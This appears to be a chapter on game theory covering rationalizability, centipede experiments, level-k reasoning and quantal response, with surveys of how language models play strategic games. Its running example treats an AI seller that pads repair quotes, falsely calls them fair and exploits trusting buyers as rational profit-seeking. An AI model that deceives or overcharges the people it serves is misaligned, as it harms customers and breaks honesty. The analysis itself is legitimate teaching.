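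| 3 | No check | A quick check pays the buyer more against Padded and against Extreme | The buyer is rational, and knows that the AI is rational and knows that she is |
| 4 | Extreme | Against a quick check, Padded pays the AI 2 and Extreme pays −1 | The AI is rational and knows that the buyer meets the round 3 assumption |

The buyer makes a quick check, the AI pads, and they get 7 and 2. This is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, but here the players' correct conjectures follow from the reasoning instead of being assumed. Each round of reasoning also requires the corresponding knowledge of payoffs. An AI that doesn't know how much the buyer dislikes full checks can't rule them out, so it may still quote Fair.

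The rounds remove strictly dominated strategies, while the definition is about best responses. With two players, these criteria are equivalent, because a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when no conjecture makes it a best response. A dominated strategy can't be a best response. The converse is less obvious, because a strategy may never be a best response even though no single alternative always beats it.

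Suppose the AI has hidden a surcharge in either the parts bill or the labour bill. The buyer can study one bill closely, which is worth 10 if she picks the right one and 0 otherwise, or skim both, which is worth 4 either way. Studying the parts bill doesn't dominate skimming, and neither does studying the labour bill. But she must think at least one of the bills is 50% or more likely to contain the surcharge, and she can expect at least 5 from studying that one, so skimming is never a best response. Tossing a coin to decide which bill to study is worth 5 on average wherever the surcharge is, so this mixed strategy dominates skimming. Pearce proved that a strategy that is never a best response is always dominated, either by a single alternative or by a mixture. If skimming were worth 6, it would be undominated and would be the best response for a buyer who thought the surcharge about equally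 likely to be in either bill.

With three or more players, Bernheim's definition can rule out more strategies than elimination does, because he doesn't allow conjectures in which the opponents' choices are correlated. He would therefore rule out the conjecture of Matt, the bettor in Aumann and Brandenburger's example, who thought the two coins would probably match.

Brandl and Brandt show that their inheritance condition can replace common knowledge of rationality in deriving the rationalizable strategies. If different beliefs can justify different plausible actions of the same player, the most permissive rule that satisfies inheritance selects exactly the rationalizable strategies.

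### Nothing goes in the quote game

In the original quote game, elimination removes nothing, because each option is a best response to some conjecture. All four cells of the table are therefore possible, and the AI may get anything from −1 to 4 and the buyer anything from 6 to 10.

A rational player always expects to get at least her security level, because she could choose the safe strategy instead, but she may get less. The buyer who accepts expects at least 8 but gets 6 if the AI has padded the quote. An AI that pads the quote because it is confident she will accept likewise gets −1 if she compares.

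Even in a game with a single equilibrium, rational players may prefer to play something else. Bernheim describes a game whose equilibrium pays each player 3, although both could play a guessing game in which whoever outguesses the other gets 7 and the loser gets 0. Two equally good guessers would average 3.5 each, more than the equilibrium pays. But if an AI outguesses a person 60% of the time, the person averages only 2.8. She would do better with her equilibrium strategy, which pays her at least 3 against any rationalizable choice.

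### When the assumptions hold on only one side

Common knowledge of rationality treats the players symmetrically, but we may have good reason to think an AI is rational and less reason to think the person is. The elimination procedure still works if we keep only the assumptions that seem justified.

In the game with three kinds of check, suppose we know only that the AI is rational. This rules out no quote, because each one is a best response to one of the checks. If the AI also believes that the buyer is rational, it won't quote Fair, even if that belief is false. If it is false, the buyer may make a full check, which would give the AI −1.

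If the buyer is rational and believes that the AI is too, she will not make a full check, but her belief about the AI doesn't rule out any other option. To rule out making no check, she must also believe that the AI considers her rational. If the AI thought she was anxious enough to make a full check at least 90% of the time, its best response would be to quote Fair, and she could safely skip the check.

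Which beliefs matter depends on the payoffs. Suppose that in the quote game the AI gets 1 when the buyer catches it padding, perhaps because it can charge for a second diagnosis. Padding is then dominant, so a buyer who knows the AI's payoffs and believes it is rational will expect padding, compare, and get 8. A buyer who thinks of the AI as a neutral price list may accept and get 6.

In the tedious version of the quote game, where accepting is dominant for the buyer, the AI doesn't have to be very sure that she is rational. Padding beats a Fair quote whenever she is more than 20% likely to accept.

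### Relying on another player's rationality

Sometimes a player needs to be much more confident than this. Suppose an AI can take a safe payoff of 8 or rely on a person who will then choose between 5 and 4 for herself. The AI gets 10 if she takes the 5 and −100 if she takes the 4. She chooses after seeing that the AI has relied on her, so she takes the 5 if she is rational at that point.

If the AI puts the chance of this at x, relying on her has an expected payoff of 10x − 100(1 − x), which exceeds the safe payoff of 8 only if x is above 108/110, or about 98.2%. An AI that is 95% sure should take the safe payoff, because relying on her would yield only 4.5 on average. The mistake would lower her payoff by only 1, so she has little reason to be careful, but it would lower the AI's by 110. Learning how often people make small mistakes might make the AI less willing to rely on her.

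Beard and Beil (1994), in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, ran an experiment on this kind of choice. The first player could take a safe payoff or rely on the second player to choose the option that paid both of them more. In one version, that option paid the first player 10 and the second player 5. The first player was better off taking the safe payoff if they thought there was more than about a 3.6% chance that the second player would choose the other option. Nearly all the second players maximised their payoffs, but the first players were often unwilling to rely on them.

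Such caution need not be irrational, since a small doubt about the other player is enough to justify it. But this doubt seems to be only part of the explanation. *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Uncertainty in a Simple Dominance Solvable Game* describes an experiment on a similar game in which some subjects played against a computer program whose behaviour they knew, which removed any uncertainty about the opponent. The paper attributes about half of the failures to reach the best outcome to that uncertainty and the other half to the subjects' own bounded rationality.

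A capable AI might avoid mistakes and still have good reason to doubt that people will. In some later versions of the experiment, up to 27% of second players chose the worse option. If the person in the example chose it that often, the AI would lose 19.7 on average by relying on her.

### The centipede experiments

The centipede game extends this problem over several turns. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass, and each pass doubles the total money. Two teams of economists had chess players play the same version, which has the following payoffs.

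| Where the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at turn 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Second player stops at turn 2 | $2 | $8 |
| First player stops at turn 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Second player stops at turn 4 | $8 | $32 |
| First player stops at turn 5 | $64 | $16 |
| Second player stops at turn 6 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | $256 | $64 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At turn 6, the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so a player who cares only about her own money stops. The first player foresees this and stops at turn 5, taking $64 instead of $32. The same reasoning applies at each earlier turn, so the first player stops immediately and takes $4.

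A little doubt undermines this conclusion. If the first player passes at turn 1 and the second player also passes, the first can take $16 at turn 3. Passing therefore beats stopping if the chance that the second player passes is above one in seven. The same threshold applies at turns 3 and 5.

Backward induction also requires more than rationalizability. Rationalizability, as defined above, applies to a player's plan before the game begins. A second player who is certain that the game will end at turn 1 loses nothing by planning to pass at turn 6, so that plan is rationalizable. Backward induction assumes that players will be rational at every turn, including those they don't expect to reach. The economist Philip Reny pointed out in 1992 that common belief in rationality cannot hold after a pass at turn 1, because the player who passed has done what a rational player supposedly would not.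 The second player then has less reason to expect rational play later, so passing at turn 1 may be rational.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, tested whether chess players, who are used to reasoning backwards, would stop the centipede game immediately. When they played each other at tournaments, 69% of first players did. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) tabulates the data from 211 pairs. All 26 grandmasters who moved first stopped at turn 1, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, the next title down. Among students who played the game once, only 7.5% stopped at turn 1.

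Palacios-Huerta and Volij then paired chess players and students in different combinations in a laboratory, where each subject played ten games. Only 3% of games between students ended at turn 1, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013). The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* reports that this outcome was ten times as common when students played against chess players. Chess players stopped at turn 1 less often against students than against each other.

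Facing a chess player presumably didn't make the students better at backward induction, so it probably changed what they expected their opponents to do. Palacios-Huerta and Volij conclude that a player's own rationality and her assessment of her opponent's matter more than altruism. This is some of the best evidence that weaker players adjust to a stronger opponent when they know they are facing one. Over ten games, though, the students could also have learned from how their opponents played.

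In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the tournament experiment with 206 chess players in the United States and got very different results. Only 3.9% of first players stopped at turn 1, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did. First players who passed at turn 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have got by stopping.

The same subjects played Race to 100, which tests backward induction without involving beliefs about the opponent. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 10 can then bring it to 20, 30 and so on up to 100, whatever the opponent does. In 57% of pairs, one player took control at 10, the earliest possible point. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, which made the winning totals the less obvious 1, 12, 23 and so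 on, only 13% solved the game at the first opportunity.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at turn 1. Passing therefore doesn't show that a player can't reason backwards.

Small differences in procedure probably don't explain why the two tournament experiments disagree. Levitt and colleagues had each pair play three games together, whereas Palacios-Huerta and Volij had each pair play only one. But among pairs who played the centipede game before either race, even fewer, 1.9%, stopped at turn 1. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, since some agree on draws or split prize money in advance. One grandmaster explained that he would stop against an enemy, but this opponent was a friend he could trust.

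A likelier explanation, which includes theirs, is that the two groups expected different behavior from their opponents. A player does best to stop if most others stop, and to pass if most others pass. In the American experiment, 37% of second players who reached turn 6 passed, even though this cost them $64. A first player at turn 5 gains on average by passing if the chance of this is above one in seven, so anyone who expected the actual rate was right to pass. Both groups may have consisted mostly of rational players with fairly accurate beliefs about their opponents. If so, we can't infer whether rationality is common knowledge from a grandmaster's title or from skill at backward induction.

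People also form beliefs about a computer beyond whether it is rational. In *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, Ghosh and Heifetz (2017) had 50 people play 48 centipede-like games against a computer. In the earlier experiment they built on, participants knew that the computer was always optimising against some belief about their future play. When asked to explain their strategies, Ghosh and Heifetz's participants gave answers that most often depended on their own attitude to risk and the one they attributed to the computer. Two people who know that an AI is rational may therefore still form quite different conjectures about it.

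### Does it predict too little?

The usual complaint about rationalizability is that it rules out too little. Bernheim himself calls the number of rationalizable strategies a "severe problem" for prediction. He shows that the rationalizable strategies coincide with the equilibrium strategies only under demanding conditions. One is that players who keep best responding to each other's last move must reach equilibrium wherever they start. They do in the game with three kinds of check, but in the quote game they cycle through the four cells forever.

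Rationalizability can also permit choices that make little sense. Bernheim credits the economist Mark Machina with a game in which two players each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. Naming 1 never loses, yet every number is rationalizable, because it is a best response for a player who is certain that the other will name a higher one.

Bernheim's remedy is to assume that each player assigns at least a tiny probability to every choice the other could make, after which only 1 survives. This assumption also matters in the version of the quote game where the AI loses nothing when the buyer catches it. Any chance that she accepts makes padding strictly better for the AI, so it pads, and a buyer who follows this reasoning compares. But in the original quote game, the assumption doesn't eliminate any choices.

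The reply to the complaint is that a wide prediction may accurately reflect what anyone knows. The buyer knows that the AI will do what it thinks pays best, but she doesn't know what it expects of her. A forecast that it will be fair 50% of the time is more precise but no more informative, and Weinstein and Yildiz showed how easily small differences in beliefs can change such forecasts. This reply is convincing if the aim is to predict. It is less helpful to a buyer who has to choose, since both her options are rationalizable. She needs another basis for her decision, such as her security level or a record of how often the AI has padded quotes.

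In other games, rationalizability predicts too much for players who differ greatly in sophistication. The single outcome in the game with three kinds of check depends on four rounds of reasoning, and Bernheim doubts that people examine their beliefs through enough levels for the full theory to apply. It is safer to carry out only the rounds whose assumptions seem justified. A buyer who believes that the AI is rational and that it considers her rational can expect a Padded or an Extreme quote. A quick check is her best response to both, so she doesn't need the fourth round.

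## Unequal depth of reasoning, in theory and in experiments with people and AI

Many conjectures can be rationalizable in the same game, but level-k models assign each player only one. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, and so on. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced this approach in 1994, and Rosemarie Nagel used it in 1995 to explain how people play a guessing game. Level-k models offer a simple way to study what an AI gains by reasoning more steps than a person.

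### The guessing game

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

If level-0 players pick at random, their guesses average 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which gets closer to 0 as k rises but never reaches it.

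*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) illustrates the levels with messages between teammates. A level-1 player expects the others to choose about 50 to 55 and suggests 35. A level-2 player thinks that people who expect 60 will play 40, so suggests two thirds of 40.

If everyone else in a large group is at level 1 and guesses 33.3, the target is 22.2 and a level-2 player wins. A player who guesses 0, the equilibrium strategy, misses the target by 22.2 and comes last, because the level-1 players miss it by 11.1. The best guess is always two-thirds of the others' average, so 0 is right only if the others guess 0 too.

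In Nagel's experiment, students played in groups of 15 to 18. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, report that the students' average guess was 36.7. Two thirds of that is 24.5, which is closest to the level-2 guess.

Real groups contain people who reason to different depths. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, the proportion of people who reason j steps follows a Poisson distribution, f(j) = e^(−τ) τ^j / j!, where τ is the average number of steps. A player who reasons k steps believes that everyone else reasons fewer steps, and scales up the actual proportions at those lower steps so that they add up to 1.

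Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give an example with τ = 1.5, which is about the average that Camerer, Ho and Chong found to fit many games. A step-2 player then believes that 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. The same calculation gives the guesses at higher steps.

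| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

The two models differ most for very deep reasoners. A level-10 player guesses 0.9 because she thinks everyone else is at level 9, which is badly wrong in a group of ordinary people. A step-10 player in the cognitive hierarchy model guesses 22.3, almost exactly two thirds of the group's true average, because her calculation includes nearly everyone. Deep reasoners in this model understand shallow ones well, but shallow reasoners don't know that deep ones exist. This seems a better description of an AI with good data on people. But the model assumes that deeper reasoners know the true proportions of shallower ones, so experiments have to test whether a particular AI does.

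### Levels in the quote game

To apply level-k to the quote game, suppose a level-0 seller quotes Fair. A level-1 buyer trusts the quote and accepts, so a level-2 seller pads. A level-3 buyer expects padding and compares, so a level-4 seller quotes Fair. A level-5 buyer accepts, and the cycle repeats.

| Buyer's level | Buyer | AI one step above her | AI's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
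| 1 | Accepts | Pads | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | Compares | Quotes Fair | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | Accepts | Pads | 4 | 6 |

The AI is exactly one step ahead in every row, but it earns 4 from some buyers and nothing from others. If it mistakes a level-3 buyer for a level-1 buyer, it pads, she catches it, and it gets −1. If it mistakes a level-1 buyer for a level-3 buyer, it quotes Fair and gives up a profit of 4. Deeper reasoning doesn't reliably help the buyer either, since the level-5 buyer does worse than the level-3 buyer. Players benefit from judging each other's level correctly.

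The AI can do fairly well by knowing only the proportion of buyers at each level. Suppose 60% of buyers are at level 1 and 40% are at level 3. Padding every quote earns 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2 per buyer. An AI that can also identify each buyer's level pads only the level-1 buyers' quotes and earns 2.4 per buyer. Identifying individual buyers therefore adds 0.4, and most of the AI's advantage comes from knowing that trusting buyers are common.

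The AI also has to know where the buyer's reasoning starts. If she assumes that a level-0 seller always pads, she compares at level 1 and accepts at level 3, the opposite of what the table shows. The theory doesn't specify which starting point is correct. Hers might come from her experience with her last garage or from a news story about AI, so an AI that knows her level but not her starting point could still get her choice wrong.

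### Deceiving naive players

The AI can also try to influence the buyer by telling her that the quote is fair. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), the economist Vincent Crawford studied messages that may be false and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. His leading example is the Allies' pretence in 1944 that they would land at Calais rather than Normandy. If everyone is rational and this is common knowledge, the receiver should ignore such a message from an enemy. Crawford therefore added naive players, such as receivers who believe whatever they hear, to a population of sophisticated ones. Depending on the case, the sophisticated players either exploit the naive ones without being fooled themselves or use strategies that protect everyone from exploitation.

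Both can happen in a version of the quote game. Suppose the AI calls every quote fair. Trusting buyers believe it and accept, sophisticated buyers ignore the message, and the AI can't tell them apart. If 30% of buyers are trusting, padding earns the AI 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 on average even if all the sophisticated buyers compare, so it always pads. The sophisticated buyers compare and get 8, while the trusting ones get 6.

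If only 10% of buyers are trusting and the sophisticated buyers all compare, the AI would lose 0.5 per buyer by always padding. In equilibrium, the sophisticated buyers accept about 11% of the time, which brings acceptance among all buyers to 20%, and the AI is fair half the time. The trusting buyers then get 8 on average, the same as everyone else, because the sophisticated buyers compare often enough to deter the AI from always padding. The trusting buyers lose this protection if the AI learns to recognise them.

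### What people expect of AI opponents

The students who stopped the centipede game sooner against chess players seem to have expected deeper reasoning from them. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested whether people expect the same from AI. In April 2024, 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, so Barak and Costa-Gomes could compare each student's guesses against the two kinds of opponent.

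The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 on average, while 38% guessed higher, by 7 on average. Much of the difference came from students who guessed 0, whose share rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3% against the models.

Students who were good at strategic reasoning seemed more likely to guess 0 against the models. Barak and Costa-Gomes identified these students by several tests, including whether they had found the best strategy in a two-player version of the game. About 36% of them guessed 0, compared with 10% of the others, but the group had fewer than 20 members and the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

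Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. This is an odd reason to choose 0, because the players would also share the prize equally if they all chose the same other number, and cooperating would not make the total prize larger.

The games against people always came first, so some students may have guessed lower against the models because they had had more time to think. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against people was the first task students did. Excluding that session, the average guess was only 4.1 lower against the models than against people, which was not statistically significant, though guesses of 0 still roughly tripled.

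The students who expected the models to guess 0 were wrong. Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, guessed 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two guesses of 50 in a three-player game. But a guess of 0 would have lost against four or more players who all guessed 50. Overestimating an AI can therefore do as much harm as underestimating it, depending on the game.

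People do not always adjust to AI opponents. In the campaign-trip tournaments that Dagaev and colleagues ran, people hardly changed their strategies when language models joined. This may be because the guessing game has an obvious response to a more rational opponent, which is to guess lower. Predicting how a more rational opponent would divide the trips is much harder.

### What language models expect of people

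Early language models were shallow reasoners. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) placed the tested models between levels 0 and 1, below the people in earlier experiments. Kader and Lee found that GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 also did worse than typical human subjects. But models trained to reason step by step before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, reasoned one or two levels deeper on average and often matched or exceeded people.

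Deeper reasoning brings a different risk, guessing too low. Alekseenko and colleagues had each of five models take the place of one player in earlier experiments with people. In Nagel's version with 18 players, all five guessed lower than the students had. They describe this as more sophisticated play, but a lower guess is better only if it is closer to the target. If the other 17 players guessed as Nagel's students did, the winning number would be about 24 when the target is two thirds of the average and about 13 when it is half.

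| Player | Average guess, two thirds (target about 24) | Average guess, half (target about 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Llama and Gemini guessed too low in both games, and Llama's guesses would have been good only against opponents who were close to equilibrium. Claude guessed too low in one game and about right in the other. The GPT models guessed close to the target in the two-thirds game but too high in the one-half game. Their guesses barely changed between the games, which suggests they may have been reproducing a memorized answer. The prompt also described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so the guesses may partly imitate a student's.

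The models adjusted to their opponents. In a two-thirds game, Gemini's average guess was 24.9 when Alekseenko and colleagues described the other players as people with low scores on a test of reflective thinking, and 0.4 when they described them as people with high scores. A lower guess makes sense against high scorers, but 0.4 would win only if they guessed close to 0, which seems unlikely given that audiences at game theory conferences averaged 19.

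With only two players, neither needs to judge the other's level of reasoning. The average is halfway between the two numbers, and two thirds of it is always closer to the lower one, so the lower number wins. A guess of 0 can therefore never lose and is weakly dominant. None of the five models' 500 answers in two-player games explained this. GPT-4o mini, for example, started from an average of 50, worked down to 33 and chose 22, as a level-2 player would in a large group. Llama's average guess against a conference audience was 0.9, so it often chose the right number without giving the right reason. Many people miss the dominant strategy too. Only 16 of Barak and Costa-Gomes's 72 students chose 0 in at least one of their two-player games.

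Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven, mostly older or smaller ones, did not adjust sensibly to the opponent. The median guess of the other 21 was 20 against people and 0 against other AI models. A guess of 20 is fairly close to the winning number in Nagel's experiment, so these models predicted human play reasonably well. Kim interprets the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but a model could also produce it by repeating the common view that computers are more logical than people.

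A wrong guess can come from a wrong belief about the opponent or from a poor response to a correct belief. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separated these causes in tests of OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Qwen 3 and Mistral Small 3.2. They first told each model how deeply its opponent reasoned and checked whether it chose the best response. Most of the models could do so even when the opponent reasoned fairly deeply, including in a new game they could not have memorised. Many of the errors in the guessing game were mistakes with decimals.

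Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then let the models form their own beliefs. Against people, five of the eight models played most often at level 2, two at level 3 and one at level 4. Six played the equilibrium against experts, and all eight did against copies of themselves. The models could reason more deeply than they did against people, and their written reasoning sometimes reached a higher level before returning to a lower one. A good player should limit its depth in this way when facing opponents who reason less deeply.

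The models did worse in a game where best responses form a cycle, as they do in the quote game. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount, and a player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The equilibrium is mixed, but the models kept choosing the same number or the same few numbers. An opponent who noticed the pattern could have exploited it.

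Newer models can still struggle to work out an opponent's level from its behaviour. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 in four games designed so that almost every level leads to a different action, whereas in many games a level-2 player acts just like a level-0 player. When told the opponent's level, every model came within one level of the correct play in at least 80% of trials in every game. Claude often stopped exactly one level short, though each step it took was correct.

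When the models instead saw 30 of the opponent's past choices, the results varied widely. Even with the most predictable opponents, they found the exact best response in 80% to 91% of trials in a version of the money-request game but in under 3% in a bargaining game. In an auction they found it in only 10% to 18% of trials, though they were usually within one level. The models also identified level-0 opponents correctly but then reasoned several steps too far when responding to them. An AI that did this in the quote game could recognise a buyer who always accepts and still treat her as a suspicious one.

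Two other studies from 2026 suggest that current models can read people well in some respects and poorly in others. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models beat computer opponents at repeated rock-paper-scissors more often than people do. Winning consistently requires detecting patterns in the opponent's play, so this is direct evidence that the models are better at detecting them. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a wide range of behavioural tasks. General-purpose models were relatively good at predicting people's average response but underestimated how much people differ. The average is what matters in the guessing game, but a seller who treats every customer as average will pad the price for some who compare offers and charge a fair price to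 some who would have accepted anything.

### Do people have a stable level?

An AI can use a buyer's level to predict her behavior only if the level carries over from one situation to another. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested this in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2015), in which the same people played two families of games. Players' estimated levels in one family did not correlate with their levels in the other. Even knowing that one player reasoned more deeply than another in one family did not help predict which of them would reason more deeply in the other. Levels were fairly consistent within one of the families but not within the other.

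This is a serious objection to treating a level as a personal trait, like height. How someone plays the guessing game is probably a poor predictor of whether she will check a repair bill. The AI would do better to study how people respond to repair quotes, and with thousands of customers it could do so without using levels.

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta propose a reason why levels change. In their model, each further step of reasoning takes effort, and a player stops when the next step no longer seems worth it. Her depth therefore depends on the stakes and on how hard she finds the game. If she thinks her opponent stopped earlier, she best responds to that opponent instead of using her full depth. In their experiments, people tended to make choices typical of deeper reasoning when the stakes were higher or when their opponents seemed more sophisticated.

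Language models may not adjust in the same way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that Qwen 2.5 models did not revise their beliefs between rounds of a game about contributing to a shared fund, whereas people's contributions fell over time. These models are older and fairly small.

Alaoui and Penta's model only partly answers the objection. Almost any level is consistent with some assumption about how much effort thinking takes, so the model can't predict a person's level in a new game unless we can measure that effort separately. But it does predict that people reason more deeply when the stakes rise. A buyer who accepts a quote for a new wiper blade without thinking much about it may move from level 1 to level 3 when the repair costs a month's wages. An AI that has learned from small repairs that padding quotes works would then pad the quote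 for the large one and be caught.

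## Quantal response: players who make errors at different rates

A level-k player always chooses the best response to her beliefs, though these may be wrong. In quantal response models, players know how often the others choose each option but sometimes pick a worse option, and they do so less often the more the mistake would lower their payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey built a solution concept on this idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995).

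The idea comes from the psychology of perception. When people judge which of two lights is brighter, they are usually right if the difference is large and close to guessing if it is small. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the same pattern applies to expected payoffs. For example, a buyer may often make mistakes that waste the price of a coffee, but never one that wastes a month's wages.

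### The logit formula

Suppose a player has two options with expected payoffs π₁ and π₂. In the usual version, called logit, she chooses the first with probability

e^(λπ₁) / (e^(λπ₁) + e^(λπ₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(π₁ − π₂))).

Here λ is her precision, and only the difference between the payoffs matters. In the quote game, if the AI always pads, comparing is worth 2 more than accepting. A buyer compares 50% of the time with a precision of 0, 73% with 0.5, 88% with 1, and 98% with 2.

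One way to derive the formula is to suppose that she sees each payoff with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and come from the same bell-like "extreme value" distribution, her choices follow the formula exactly. The errors can be mistakes, or they can represent things an observer can't see, such as her being late for work that day.

Precision depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so the model predicts that the same buyer will choose more reliably when the repair costs more. For the same reason, a λ of 1 may describe quite different people in different games. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect the precision that fits one experiment to fit another.

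In a quantal response equilibrium, every player's choices follow such a formula. As in Nash equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about the others' choice probabilities, but they don't always choose a best response. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a quantal response equilibrium exists and that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors disappear.

This small change removes one of the odder predictions of Nash equilibrium, which is that a player's mixing probabilities don't depend on her own payoffs. In a version of matching pennies that Goeree and colleagues discuss, the player who wants a match gets 10 for matching on heads but only 2 for matching on tails. Nash equilibrium still predicts that this player will show heads half the time, but people in experiments show heads more often, as quantal response equilibrium predicts.

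### An exact AI and an error-prone buyer

Suppose now that the AI seller always chooses its best response, while the buyer has precision λ. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) calls an equilibrium in which only one player makes errors a "quantal Nash equilibrium."

If the AI is fair with probability p, accepting is worth 4p − 2 more to the buyer than comparing, so she compares with probability q = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(4p − 2))). The AI is still indifferent only when q is 0.8, because its payoffs have not changed. For q to be 0.8, e^(λ(4p − 2)) must equal ¼, which gives

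p = 0.5 − ln 4 / (4λ).

This falls as her precision λ falls, and reaches zero when λ is ln 4 / 2, or about 0.693. At any lower precision, the AI pads every quote.

| Buyer's precision λ | AI quotes Fair | Buyer compares | AI's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% | 80% | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 33% | 80% | 0 | 7.86 |
| 1 | 15% | 80% | 0 | 7.72 |
| 0.693 | 0% | 80% | 0 | 7.60 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 73% | 0.34 | 7.46 |
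| 0 | 0% | 50% | 1.50 | 7 |

As long as the buyer's precision is at least 0.693, her errors cost her up to 0.4 per repair and the AI gains nothing. Over 100 repairs with an exact buyer, the AI pads 50 quotes. She accepts 10 of them, which earns the AI 40, and catches the other 40, which costs it 40. If the buyer's precision is 1, the AI pads about 85 quotes. She accepts 17, which earns the AI 68, and catches 68, which costs it 68. She overpays by 28 more than the exact buyer does, but the AI loses that extra 28 because it is caught more often.

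The AI ends up in this position because it pads more whenever she compares less than 80% of the time. More padding makes comparing more clearly the better choice, so even a careless buyer compares more often, until the AI has no reason to pad more. This adjustment fails only when the AI already pads every quote, because it can no longer get her to compare more often and begins to profit from her errors.

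### When precision hurts the AI

An AI that makes errors can do better than an exact one in this game. Suppose the AI and the buyer both have a precision of 1. In equilibrium, the AI is fair 33% of the time and the buyer compares 66% of the time. The AI earns about 0.46 and the buyer about 7.77, both more than when the AI was exact. Against the same buyer, an AI that tosses a coin earns even more, 0.75, while the buyer earns 8.

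Each time the AI quotes Fair by mistake, it loses some profit. But because the buyer knows it makes such mistakes, she compares less often, which earns the AI more than the mistakes cost. An exact AI would benefit if she believed it would be fair half the time, but she won't believe this because she knows it will pad whenever padding is profitable. It therefore has a commitment problem, which greater precision makes worse.

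All this depends on the buyer knowing how often the AI pads. Quantal response equilibrium assumes she knows this but doesn't explain how, so it keeps the assumption of Nash equilibrium that is hardest to justify, which is that players have correct beliefs about each other's behavior.

### When players misjudge each other's precision

*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) relaxes this assumption. In its general model, each player has her own precision and her own belief about how precise the others are. She knows how players at each level of precision would behave, so she can be wrong only about how common each level is.

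Rogers and colleagues study two special cases. In "heterogeneous" quantal response equilibrium, everyone knows the true distribution of precision. In the "truncated" version, players can't imagine anyone more precise than some limit, which rises with their own precision. Rogers and colleagues justify this limit partly by evidence that people overestimate their relative skill. They also point out that someone who could work out what more precise players do would generally want to copy them.

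The truncated version includes the cognitive hierarchy model as a limiting case. Suppose precision comes in steps of 0, γ, 2γ and so on, and each player believes that everyone else is on a lower step. As γ grows, players above the bottom step choose almost exact best responses, while players on the bottom step still choose at random. Those above the bottom step then differ only in their beliefs, as in a cognitive hierarchy.

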